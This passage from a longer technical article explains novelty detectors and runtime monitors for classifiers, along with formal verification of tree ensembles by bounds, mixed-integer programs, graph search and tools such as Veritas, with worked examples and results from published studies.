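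If normal ages run from 0 to 110, we can divide them into 22 bands of 5 years. A false alarm requires an age in a band with no training example. If a band has probability p, the chance that a new input falls in it and all n training examples miss it is at most:

p × e^(−pn) ≤ 1/(e × n)

For 22 bands and 1,000 examples, the total is at most 22/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.8%. Eight such features have 22⁸, or about 55 billion, combinations of bands. To get the same 0.8% limit from this calculation, we would need about 2.5 trillion examples, although real data may fill far fewer combinations.

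Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for sources with sufficiently smooth densities, and for normal data that fill a region without dents or holes. In the second case, the detector can accept everything that lies between training examples. This method still fails if nearly all normal points lie on the region's edge. For example, if the points lie on a circle, the shape formed by joining any finite number of them misses almost all of the circle.

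They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and test datasets have convenient properties like these. However, saying that a gap exists is partly a claim about novel inputs, so normal data alone can't confirm it.

### When real attacks are rare

As we saw in the last section, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare, even if the detector ranks inputs well. The share of alarms that are real is:

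d × r / ( d × r + f × (1 − r) )

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, only 1.9% of its alarms are real. Detecting every attack would raise this only to 2.0%. With 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be real. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,200 normal test inputs with no false alarms.

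Tests usually contain a much larger share of novel inputs. In *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023) used 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images. If our example had equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, 95% of the alarms would be real.

A second detector with the same rates could check everything the first one flags. If their errors are independent, together they detect about 90% of attacks and flag 0.25% of normal inputs, so about 27% of the final alarms are real. The improvement is smaller if both misclassify the same inputs, which is likely when they use the same features.

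### Monitoring the inside of a neural network

Similarity also depends on how we describe the inputs. In the last section, detectors that compared raw features missed tiny adversarial changes that moved an input to very different leaves. For the altered age, however, comparing the raw number works better than comparing leaves.

A neural network offers the same choice, because a detector can examine the values inside the network instead of its inputs. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the on-off patterns of one layer near the output. They build the monitor in three steps:

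1. Run the training examples through the finished network.
2. For each class, store the patterns of the examples that the network classifies correctly.
3. Widen the stored set by adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ units.

The monitor flags a new input if its pattern is outside the set for the predicted class. This is much like the OC-score, but it uses units instead of trees and a fixed limit on the number of differences.

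Widening the set reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Cheng and colleagues monitored a layer of 40 units in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The table gives their percentages as counts per 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119.

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

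Without widening, the monitor caught 69% of the errors, but 684 of the 766 images it flagged were classified correctly. Widening the set with γ = 2 makes each stored pattern stand for 821 patterns, so the set can include many that no training image produced. Almost a third of the flagged images were then errors, but the monitor caught only 16% of all errors.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning always means that no sufficiently similar pattern occurred among the stored examples. The output can still be right when there is a warning, or wrong when there isn't one.

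The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records ranges instead of on-off patterns. For each class, it stores the lowest and highest training value of every unit in the monitored layer. These ranges form a box, and the monitor flags an input if any unit's value is outside its range for the predicted class. Unlike the outer leaves of a tree, these boxes extend no further than the training values.

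We can compare the two monitors on the small network from an earlier section, whose units compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 5). If the training inputs run from 0 to 10 and all belong to one class, the box allows values from 0 to 10 for the first unit and from 0 to 5 for the second.

| Input | Unit values | Output | Pattern monitor | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1,000 | 1,000 and 995 | −990 | accepts | flags |
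| x = −1,000 | 0 and 0 | 0 | accepts | accepts |

The pattern monitor accepts x = 1,000 because both units are on, as they are at x = 6. Neither monitor can distinguish x = −1,000 from x = 0, since both units are off at both inputs. A range check on x itself would flag both extreme inputs.

A box can also contain large areas without data. If the training examples produce the values (0, 0) and (10, 10), the box around them includes (0, 10). Henzinger and colleagues reduce this empty space by dividing each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster, but normal inputs are then more likely to fall just outside the boxes. Designers can enlarge the boxes to avoid these false alarms, at the risk of accepting more novel inputs.

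*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes rather than more precise shapes after a preliminary study of the alternatives, partly because of the computation involved. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a more tolerant monitor that flags an input only if enough units are outside their ranges. It notes that these methods generally don't specify which layer to monitor, so the designer has to decide which similarities matter.

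### Whether any detector leads everywhere

The best detector changes with the model and the kind of novelty. Walkowiak and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers and on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs from other classes. The table shows the AUC of three of the detectors, which use, respectively, the network's highest class probability, the distance from the centre of each class, and the local outlier factor. The best result in each row is in bold.

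| Network | Novel images | Class probability | Distance | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | House numbers | 0.922 | 0.926 | **0.958** |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | **0.872** | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| WideResNet | House numbers | 0.930 | **0.978** | 0.953 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | **0.903** | 0.890 |
| MobileNetV2 | House numbers | **0.863** | 0.854 | 0.761 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 0.823 | **0.869** | 0.850 |

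The choice of features can matter more than the choice of detector. On house numbers with MobileNetV2, the local outlier factor had the lowest AUC, 0.761. When Walkowiak and colleagues gave it features from several layers instead of only the last, its AUC rose to 0.927, higher than any result in those two rows.

Larger and more recent comparisons also found no detector that was best in every case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, ResNet-50, using eight datasets of novel inputs. The results depended on how well the detector suited the particular version, and no single measure of the network's performance on normal data, such as accuracy, reliably predicted them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports competitive average results for its method, though the method wasn't the best on every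 dataset.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests two kinds of novelty separately. For a network that recognises tissue types, these would be an unknown tissue type and an image from a completely different field. As an upper bound for detecting the second kind, the paper uses a detector based on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. A network trained on one narrow kind of image may not represent the differences that make other images easy to recognise as novel.

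Combining detectors can help. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports better results across various models and datasets. Walkowiak and colleagues do too, but they trained their combination on a sample of both the familiar and the novel images, which isn't possible when the novelties are unknown. A combination that produces one score per input also still has the kind of blind spot that Zhang and colleagues describe, even if fewer real inputs fall in it.

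### Using detectors for known risks

These limits matter less if we know which changes to expect. A hospital that plans to buy a new scanner can collect some images from that scanner and measure how many the detector flags. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases. The method that worked best across the shifts in the study was fine-tuning the network to separate familiar from unfamiliar images with an "energy" score, which combines all the network's class scores. It also preserved accuracy on familiar images.

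A detector that works for one kind of change in the data may not work for another. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods for a related task, predicting a model's accuracy on changed data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. Existing methods worked for some changes, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for every complex change that occurs in practice.

A detector can also be useful even if most of its alarms are false, provided that responding to them takes little effort. Garov and Chaudhuri describe abstaining, or giving no answer, as the simplest response. In the digit experiment, the unwidened monitor would pass 766 of every 10,000 images to a person. The network would misclassify 37 of the remaining 9,234, or 0.4%, compared with 1.2% without the monitor. With γ = 2, a person would check only 60 images, but the error rate on the rest would still be 1.0%. The right setting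 depends on the effort of checking an image and the harm a mistake would do.

Reviewers who see only flagged inputs can't measure what the detector misses, so they should also check a random sample of the accepted ones. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the 3/n rule puts the error rate among accepted inputs below about 1%, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same.

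## Can reachable behaviour be read from the model instead of from data?

A trained tree ensemble contains all the thresholds and leaf values that determine its output. Verification is a computation that uses them to check whether a property holds for every input in a stated domain, including those that no dataset contains. If it finishes, it produces either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

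Some faults are visible in a single leaf, like the extra 1,000 in the altered ensemble that passed every test. Most are harder to find because they depend on a combination of leaves in different trees.

### Adding up the largest leaves

Adding up the largest leaf value in each tree gives a quick upper bound on an ensemble's output, because no tree can contribute more than its largest leaf. For 25 trees of depth 10, computing this bound requires checking at most 25,600 leaves, although they form up to 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ combinations.

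The sum may be unreachable. Suppose the two trees that split x at 0 and 5 now have leaf values A = 3, B = 1, C = 1 and D = 4.

| Leaf pair | Inputs that fit | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | x ≤ 0 | 4 |
| B, C | 0 < x ≤ 5 | 2 |
| B, D | x > 5 | 5 |
| A, D | none | 7, never produced |

The largest leaves are A and D, so the bound is 7, but the true maximum is 5. The bound therefore proves that the output stays below 8 but not that it stays below 6, although both are true.

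Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used bounds like these to check that a classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. Their random forests passed in a fraction of a second. They were bound to pass, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't leave that range. For boosted ensembles the bounds were too loose, so they had to check the possible leaf combinations. On the collision data, with six inputs, this took 2 seconds for 20 trees of depth 5 and about 2.4 hours for 25 trees of depth 15. On the digit images, they couldn't complete the check for boosted ensembles.

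They also proved that the bounds remain safe after a finishing step whose outputs never fall when its inputs rise, such as dividing by the number of trees. Their paper applies this result to softmax, which turns the scores of several classes into probabilities, but softmax doesn't meet the condition because raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. If two classes can each score between 0 and 1, the method would put both probabilities at exactly 50%, but scores of 1 and 0 give 73% and 27%. Bounding the difference between the scores before applying softmax is safer.

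### Turning the trees into equations

An exact calculation has to exclude impossible combinations such as A and D. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph did this with a mixed-integer program in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016). A mixed-integer program maximises or minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

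In the two-tree example, let p₀ be 1 if x ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, and let p₅ be 1 if x ≤ 5 and 0 otherwise. The unknowns a, b, c and d are 1 for the leaves that x reaches and 0 for the others. The program is:

maximise 3a + b + c + 4d

with a = p₀, a + b = 1, c = p₅, c + d = 1, and p₀ ≤ p₅

The last condition encodes the fact that any number that is at most 0 is also at most 5. Reaching A and D together would require p₀ = 1 and p₅ = 0, which violates this condition. The solver therefore returns 5, from B and D.

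Kantchelian and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that would flip its label. They added the condition that the output has the other label, then minimised the distance from the original input. A single equation can add a rule that connects features, such as the earlier rule that each item has exactly one colour.

The number of equations grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble. But *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that solving them can take prohibitively long with many trees or features. Kantchelian and colleagues could find the smallest changes needed to change a label for a boosted ensemble that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s with 1,000 trees of depth 4. They then trained another 1,000 trees with more than 11 million altered images to make the labels harder to change, and the solver was still searching after a day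 on a six-core processor. The new trees had a depth of 6, so each could have 64 leaves instead of 16, which may partly explain the difficulty.

For the earthquake model, Kumar used a different type of program, an SMT solver, which decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check a rule, Kumar wrote the trees as nested if-then-else expressions and had the solver search for a site that breaks the rule. If the solver proves that no such site exists, the rule holds throughout the domain.

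### Finding configurations in a graph

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the graph described earlier, which joins leaves whose boxes overlap. A choice of one leaf per tree is reachable exactly when every pair of the chosen leaves is joined.

One direction is obvious, since an input that reaches all the leaves lies in the overlap of every pair. We can prove the other direction one feature at a time:

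1. On a given feature, each leaf allows an interval of values, from just above a lower end to an upper end.
2. Let L be the highest of the lower ends and R the lowest of the upper ends.
3. The leaves with these ends overlap, so L is below R. If both ends belong to the same leaf, this is true because its interval isn't empty.
4. Any value above L and up to R is therefore inside all the intervals.
5. Choose such a value for every feature. Together, these values form an input that lies in every box.

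The proof depends on the regions being boxes. Suppose three oblique leaves require x > 0, y > 0 and x + y < 0 respectively. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three can't. Rules that connect features can cause the same problem. If every item must be red, blue or green, an item can lack any two of these colours but not all three.

For K trees with up to n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification takes time at most proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. These limits resemble the leaf and grid bounds on the number of configurations. For a fixed number of features, the time grows only polynomially with the number of trees. But with 100 trees, 32 leaves per tree and 8 features, the smaller limit is about 2.8 × 10³⁰.

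Chen and colleagues therefore developed a faster method that tightens the bound given by summing each tree's largest leaf. It combines a few trees at a time into one larger tree, keeping only the combinations of leaves that a single input can reach. Combining the two trees in our example gives a tree with three leaves, worth 4, 2 and 5. In a larger ensemble, this pair would add at most 5 to the bound instead of 7. Combining more trees at a time gives a tighter bound but takes longer.

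They used this to find a distance within which no change to an input can alter its label. The table compares these guaranteed distances with the exact distances from Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program. All features run from 0 to 1, and the distance is the largest change to any single feature.

| Dataset | Exact distance | Time per example | Guaranteed distance | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
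| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 seconds | 0.208 | 0.001 seconds |
| Covertype | 0.028 | 355 seconds | 0.022 | 3.4 seconds |
| MNIST | 0.011 | 367 seconds | 0.011 | 5.1 seconds |
| Webspam | 0.00076 | 47 seconds | 0.0005 | 0.4 seconds |
| Higgs | 0.0028 | 68 minutes | 0.0022 | 1.3 seconds |

The values are averages over 500 examples, or 50 for the exact method on Covertype, MNIST and Higgs. A guaranteed distance may be smaller than necessary, as on Webspam, but it is still valid.

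Simply dropping the whole-number requirement from the integer program worked much worse. An input could then fall partly in one leaf of a tree and partly in another, which is impossible for a real input. On Higgs, this method took 50 minutes per example and guaranteed a distance of only 0.00035.

### Searching from both sides

Combining whole trees spends time on many leaf combinations that can't affect the maximum. Veritas, a tool Devos and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead builds configurations one leaf at a time, extending the most promising ones first. For each partial configuration, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the largest compatible leaf value from each remaining tree. The total can't be higher than this sum.

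| Leaves chosen | Calculation | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| A | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| B, D | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| B, C | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The search extends B before A because B has the higher limit. It then finds the complete configuration (B, D), with a total of 5. It can stop there without extending A, because no configuration with A can exceed 4.

In a large ensemble, the search may run out of time before it finds the maximum. The highest limit among the unfinished configurations is then an upper bound on the maximum. To get a lower bound as well, Veritas temporarily gives less weight to the estimates for the remaining trees, so it completes some configurations sooner. Any complete configuration is reachable, so its output is a lower bound on the maximum.

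Suppose the search stops with a lower bound of 12 and an upper bound of 15 on the model's maximum output. This proves that the output never exceeds 16. It also disproves a rule that the output stays below 11, and provides an input that breaks it. Whether the output can exceed 14 remains unknown.

Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 problems for each of four datasets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths of 3 to 8. With a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Veritas found exact answers three to five times as often as Chen and colleagues' method. When Veritas found no exact answer, the gap between its bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three datasets and in 69% on Higgs.

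Questions about a small area around one input are much easier to answer, because inputs in that area can't reach most leaves. On handwritten digits, with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit, Devos and colleagues ran 1,260 searches for the closest image that the model would give a particular wrong label. In 99% of them, Veritas proved that its answer was the smallest possible whole-number change in pixel values.

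### What NP-hardness means

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive output is NP-complete. A method guaranteed to solve every case in polynomial time could therefore be adapted to solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the aim is to make every clause true. Each clause becomes a tree with one path that is followed only when the clause is false. If there are 13 clauses, that path's leaf holds −13 and all the other leaves hold 1. If every clause is true, the trees' outputs add up to 13. If even one is false, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Any input that gives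 a positive output therefore solves the puzzle.

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) studies feature sensitivity, or whether changing only certain features can change the prediction. Papernotes' *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (2026), a summary of a 2026 conference paper, describes a proof that deciding this is NP-hard even when each tree has a single test.

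The maximum output of such an ensemble is easy to find, because we can choose the best value for each feature separately. Sensitivity to a feature is harder to determine. Suppose the label changes at an output of 100, and the feature we are testing can add at most 1. We then have to find out whether the other features can bring the total to between 99 and 100, and choosing numbers that add up to a target is a well-known hard problem.

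These results concern the worst case over all possible ensembles, so a particular trained ensemble may not be hard to verify, as Kantchelian and colleagues' result for 1,000 trees illustrates. Once someone has found a counterexample, they can easily check it by running the model on it.

Designers can also make an ensemble easier to verify by spacing out the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01 in either direction, so its possible values span 0.02. If different trees' thresholds on the same feature are always more than 0.02 apart, changing that feature can affect at most one tree. All the trees can then reach their worst leaves at the same time, so adding up those leaves' values gives the exact worst-case output. However, restricting the thresholds may make the model less accurate.

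### Listing every configuration once

Veritas starts a new search for each question. *OC-space* (ICML 2026) instead lists all the output configurations, then uses the list to answer many questions. We find the maximum output by reading through the list once. We find the smallest change that alters an input's label by measuring the distance from the input to every box with a different label.

Suppose an input has the values 0.60 and 0.30. A box with a different label covers values up to 0.50 on the first feature and from 0.35 to 0.80 on the second. To reach this box, the first value must fall by 0.10 and the second must rise by 0.05. If we measure distance by the largest change to any feature, the box is 0.10 away. Repeating the calculation for every box with a different label and taking the smallest distance gives the exact minimum change needed to reach a different label.

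Some questions require comparing pairs of configurations. A fairness check, for example, may look for two people who differ only in sex but get different decisions. The 385,214 configurations of the 8-tree housing ensemble form about 74 billion pairs. *OC-space* uses spatial indexes, which group boxes by location, to avoid some of these comparisons. It reports that this general approach can be faster than methods designed for a single task.

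It also reports that listing all the configurations is often feasible in practice, whereas Devos and colleagues called this intractable in 2020. Both statements can be true for different ensembles. The 2020 paper concerned ensembles of up to 500 trees. The 2.4-hour check by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani went through every configuration of 25 deep trees, but those trees used only six features. Their tool could not handle even five trees when the input had 784 pixels. Even when the full list can be produced, it may be too long to search in pairs.

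### Measuring how much of the domain breaks a rule

A single counterexample shows that a rule can fail, but not how widely. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* describes BoxQTE, a tool that finds all the regions where a fairness rule fails. It works because the boxes of the output configurations cover the whole input space without overlapping. For each pair of boxes with different decisions, the tool can calculate which people would move from one to the other if only their protected attribute changed.

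Suppose a model approves loans for men aged 30 to 50 with incomes of 30,000 to 60,000, and refuses them for women aged 40 to 60 with incomes of 20,000 to 50,000. The decision then depends on sex for anyone aged 40 to 50 with an income of 30,000 to 50,000. If the domain spans ages 20 to 70 and incomes up to 100,000, this region covers 4% of the domain. BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find the pairs of boxes that contain counterexamples, so it doesn't have to check every pair.

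Akshay, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, divide the input space into a finite number of cells and count the regions where a small change to some features can cause a wrong label. One method they compare against turns the question into a logical formula and counts its solutions with a general-purpose tool.

An approximate count can also come with a guarantee. The experiments in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* set the approximate counter's two error parameters to 0.1, so its answer has at least a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.1 of the true count. The uncertainty comes from random choices within the counting method, not from a sample of real inputs.

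Like coverage by volume, these results don't measure probability. The 4% in the loan example might contain most applicants or none at all.

Testing robustness only at known examples has the opposite weakness, because it can miss other typical inputs that aren't robust. Suppose a model's label changes at x = 5. A test example at 2 is safe from changes of up to 1, but an equally typical input at 4.5 isn't. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues criticise the usual robustness measure and propose a replacement called resilience. To verify it, they combine checks around examples with an analysis that uses no data and finds parts of the input space where the allowed changes can never alter the prediction.

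### Inputs that never occur

A verifier treats all inputs in its domain as possible, so it may find a counterexample that nobody will ever encounter. Devos and colleagues trained a model to predict a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Starting from "epic" and "challenge", they used Veritas to find which extra words would raise the prediction most. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" multiplied it by nearly 100,000. Anyone could type these words, so the prediction is reachable, but the combination may be very rare among real videos.

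Data-aware methods restrict the search to inputs that resemble the dataset. Papernotes describes one such tool, Ensense, which checks feature sensitivity with mixed-integer programs and SMT solvers. Papernotes reports that improvements to the method made verification about 5 times faster for two classes and 15 times faster for more than two. According to Kumar, the framework scales to ensembles of 800 trees. Because its counterexamples stay close to real data, they are more useful evidence of how the model might fail in practice.

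Restricting the search to inputs near the dataset brings back some of the limits of data. If the tool finds no counterexample there, one may still exist further away. The dataset may also lack a group of inputs that will be common later. A narrow restriction can therefore hide important failures, but widening it may make the tool return many irrelevant inputs.

With such a restriction, Yajima and Matsui's pruning method improved compression by up to 30% over FIPE across 12 public datasets, but it gives no guarantee for inputs outside the plausible region.

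We can use fresh data to estimate how often inputs fall outside such a region. Suppose a solver has proved that a rule holds throughout a plausible region, and 10,000 new inputs all fall inside it. By the 3/n rule, fewer than 0.03% of future inputs from the same source should fall outside, with 95% confidence. The rule can fail only on those inputs, so the same limit applies to its failure rate. Testing the rule on 10,000 inputs without a failure would give the same limit, but the proof also covers rare inputs inside the region and inputs that an attacker chooses there.

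If attackers can submit anything, or a faulty sensor can produce extreme values, implausibility is a poor reason to exclude an input from the analysis. The analysis should cover every input the system accepts. Alternatively, the system can reject inputs outside the verified domain.

### How far this works for neural networks

Verifiers for ReLU networks can use similar bounds and searches. The small network from an earlier section outputs max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 5). If x is between 0 and 10, its units range from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 5. Treating the units separately gives bounds of −10 and 10 on the output. If we instead consider separately the cases where the second unit is off and on, the output is x when x is at most 5 and 10 − x when x is above 5, so its exact range is 0 to 5.

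Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so as networks grow, exact verification becomes impractical much sooner than running them does. In their 2019 review, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe a verified aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units in six layers, and other methods that handled networks with over a thousand units.

Newer tools can verify larger networks, but proofs about the largest ones usually cover only small changes to particular inputs. As of 2026, nobody can exactly verify a large language model over all possible prompts. Even with a fast enough solver, they would need a formal definition of the outputs to exclude, and nobody has an adequate one for a category as broad as "harmful answers".

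### Why a proof still needs a rule

The same problem can arise with tree ensembles. A verifier can find the highest output, but someone has to decide whether it is too high. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that the two properties they checked, robustness to small changes and a plausible output range, are generally not enough to ensure safety. A forest that always gives the wrong class a probability of 90% would pass the range check.

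Even a robustness rule has to specify which inputs must be robust and to what changes. It can't require every small change to leave the label unchanged, because a model with more than one reachable label must switch between them somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be almost identical. The type of change also matters. The hardened model that Kantchelian and colleagues trained resisted changes to a few pixels much better than the original did, but it was more vulnerable when they measured changes by their total size or by the largest change to any pixel.

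If a model chooses a series of actions, the rule may have to cover their consequences too. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* studies tree ensembles that choose actions in planning problems. Its method groups similar situations and uses a solver to find which moves between groups the model can cause. If no series of moves leads to an unsafe group, the model is safe. If one does, the series may still be impossible, because one move may end in a different situation from the one the next move requires, even though both are in the same group. The trees don't contain the effects of actions, so the analyst has to specify these in advance, along with which situations are unsafe.
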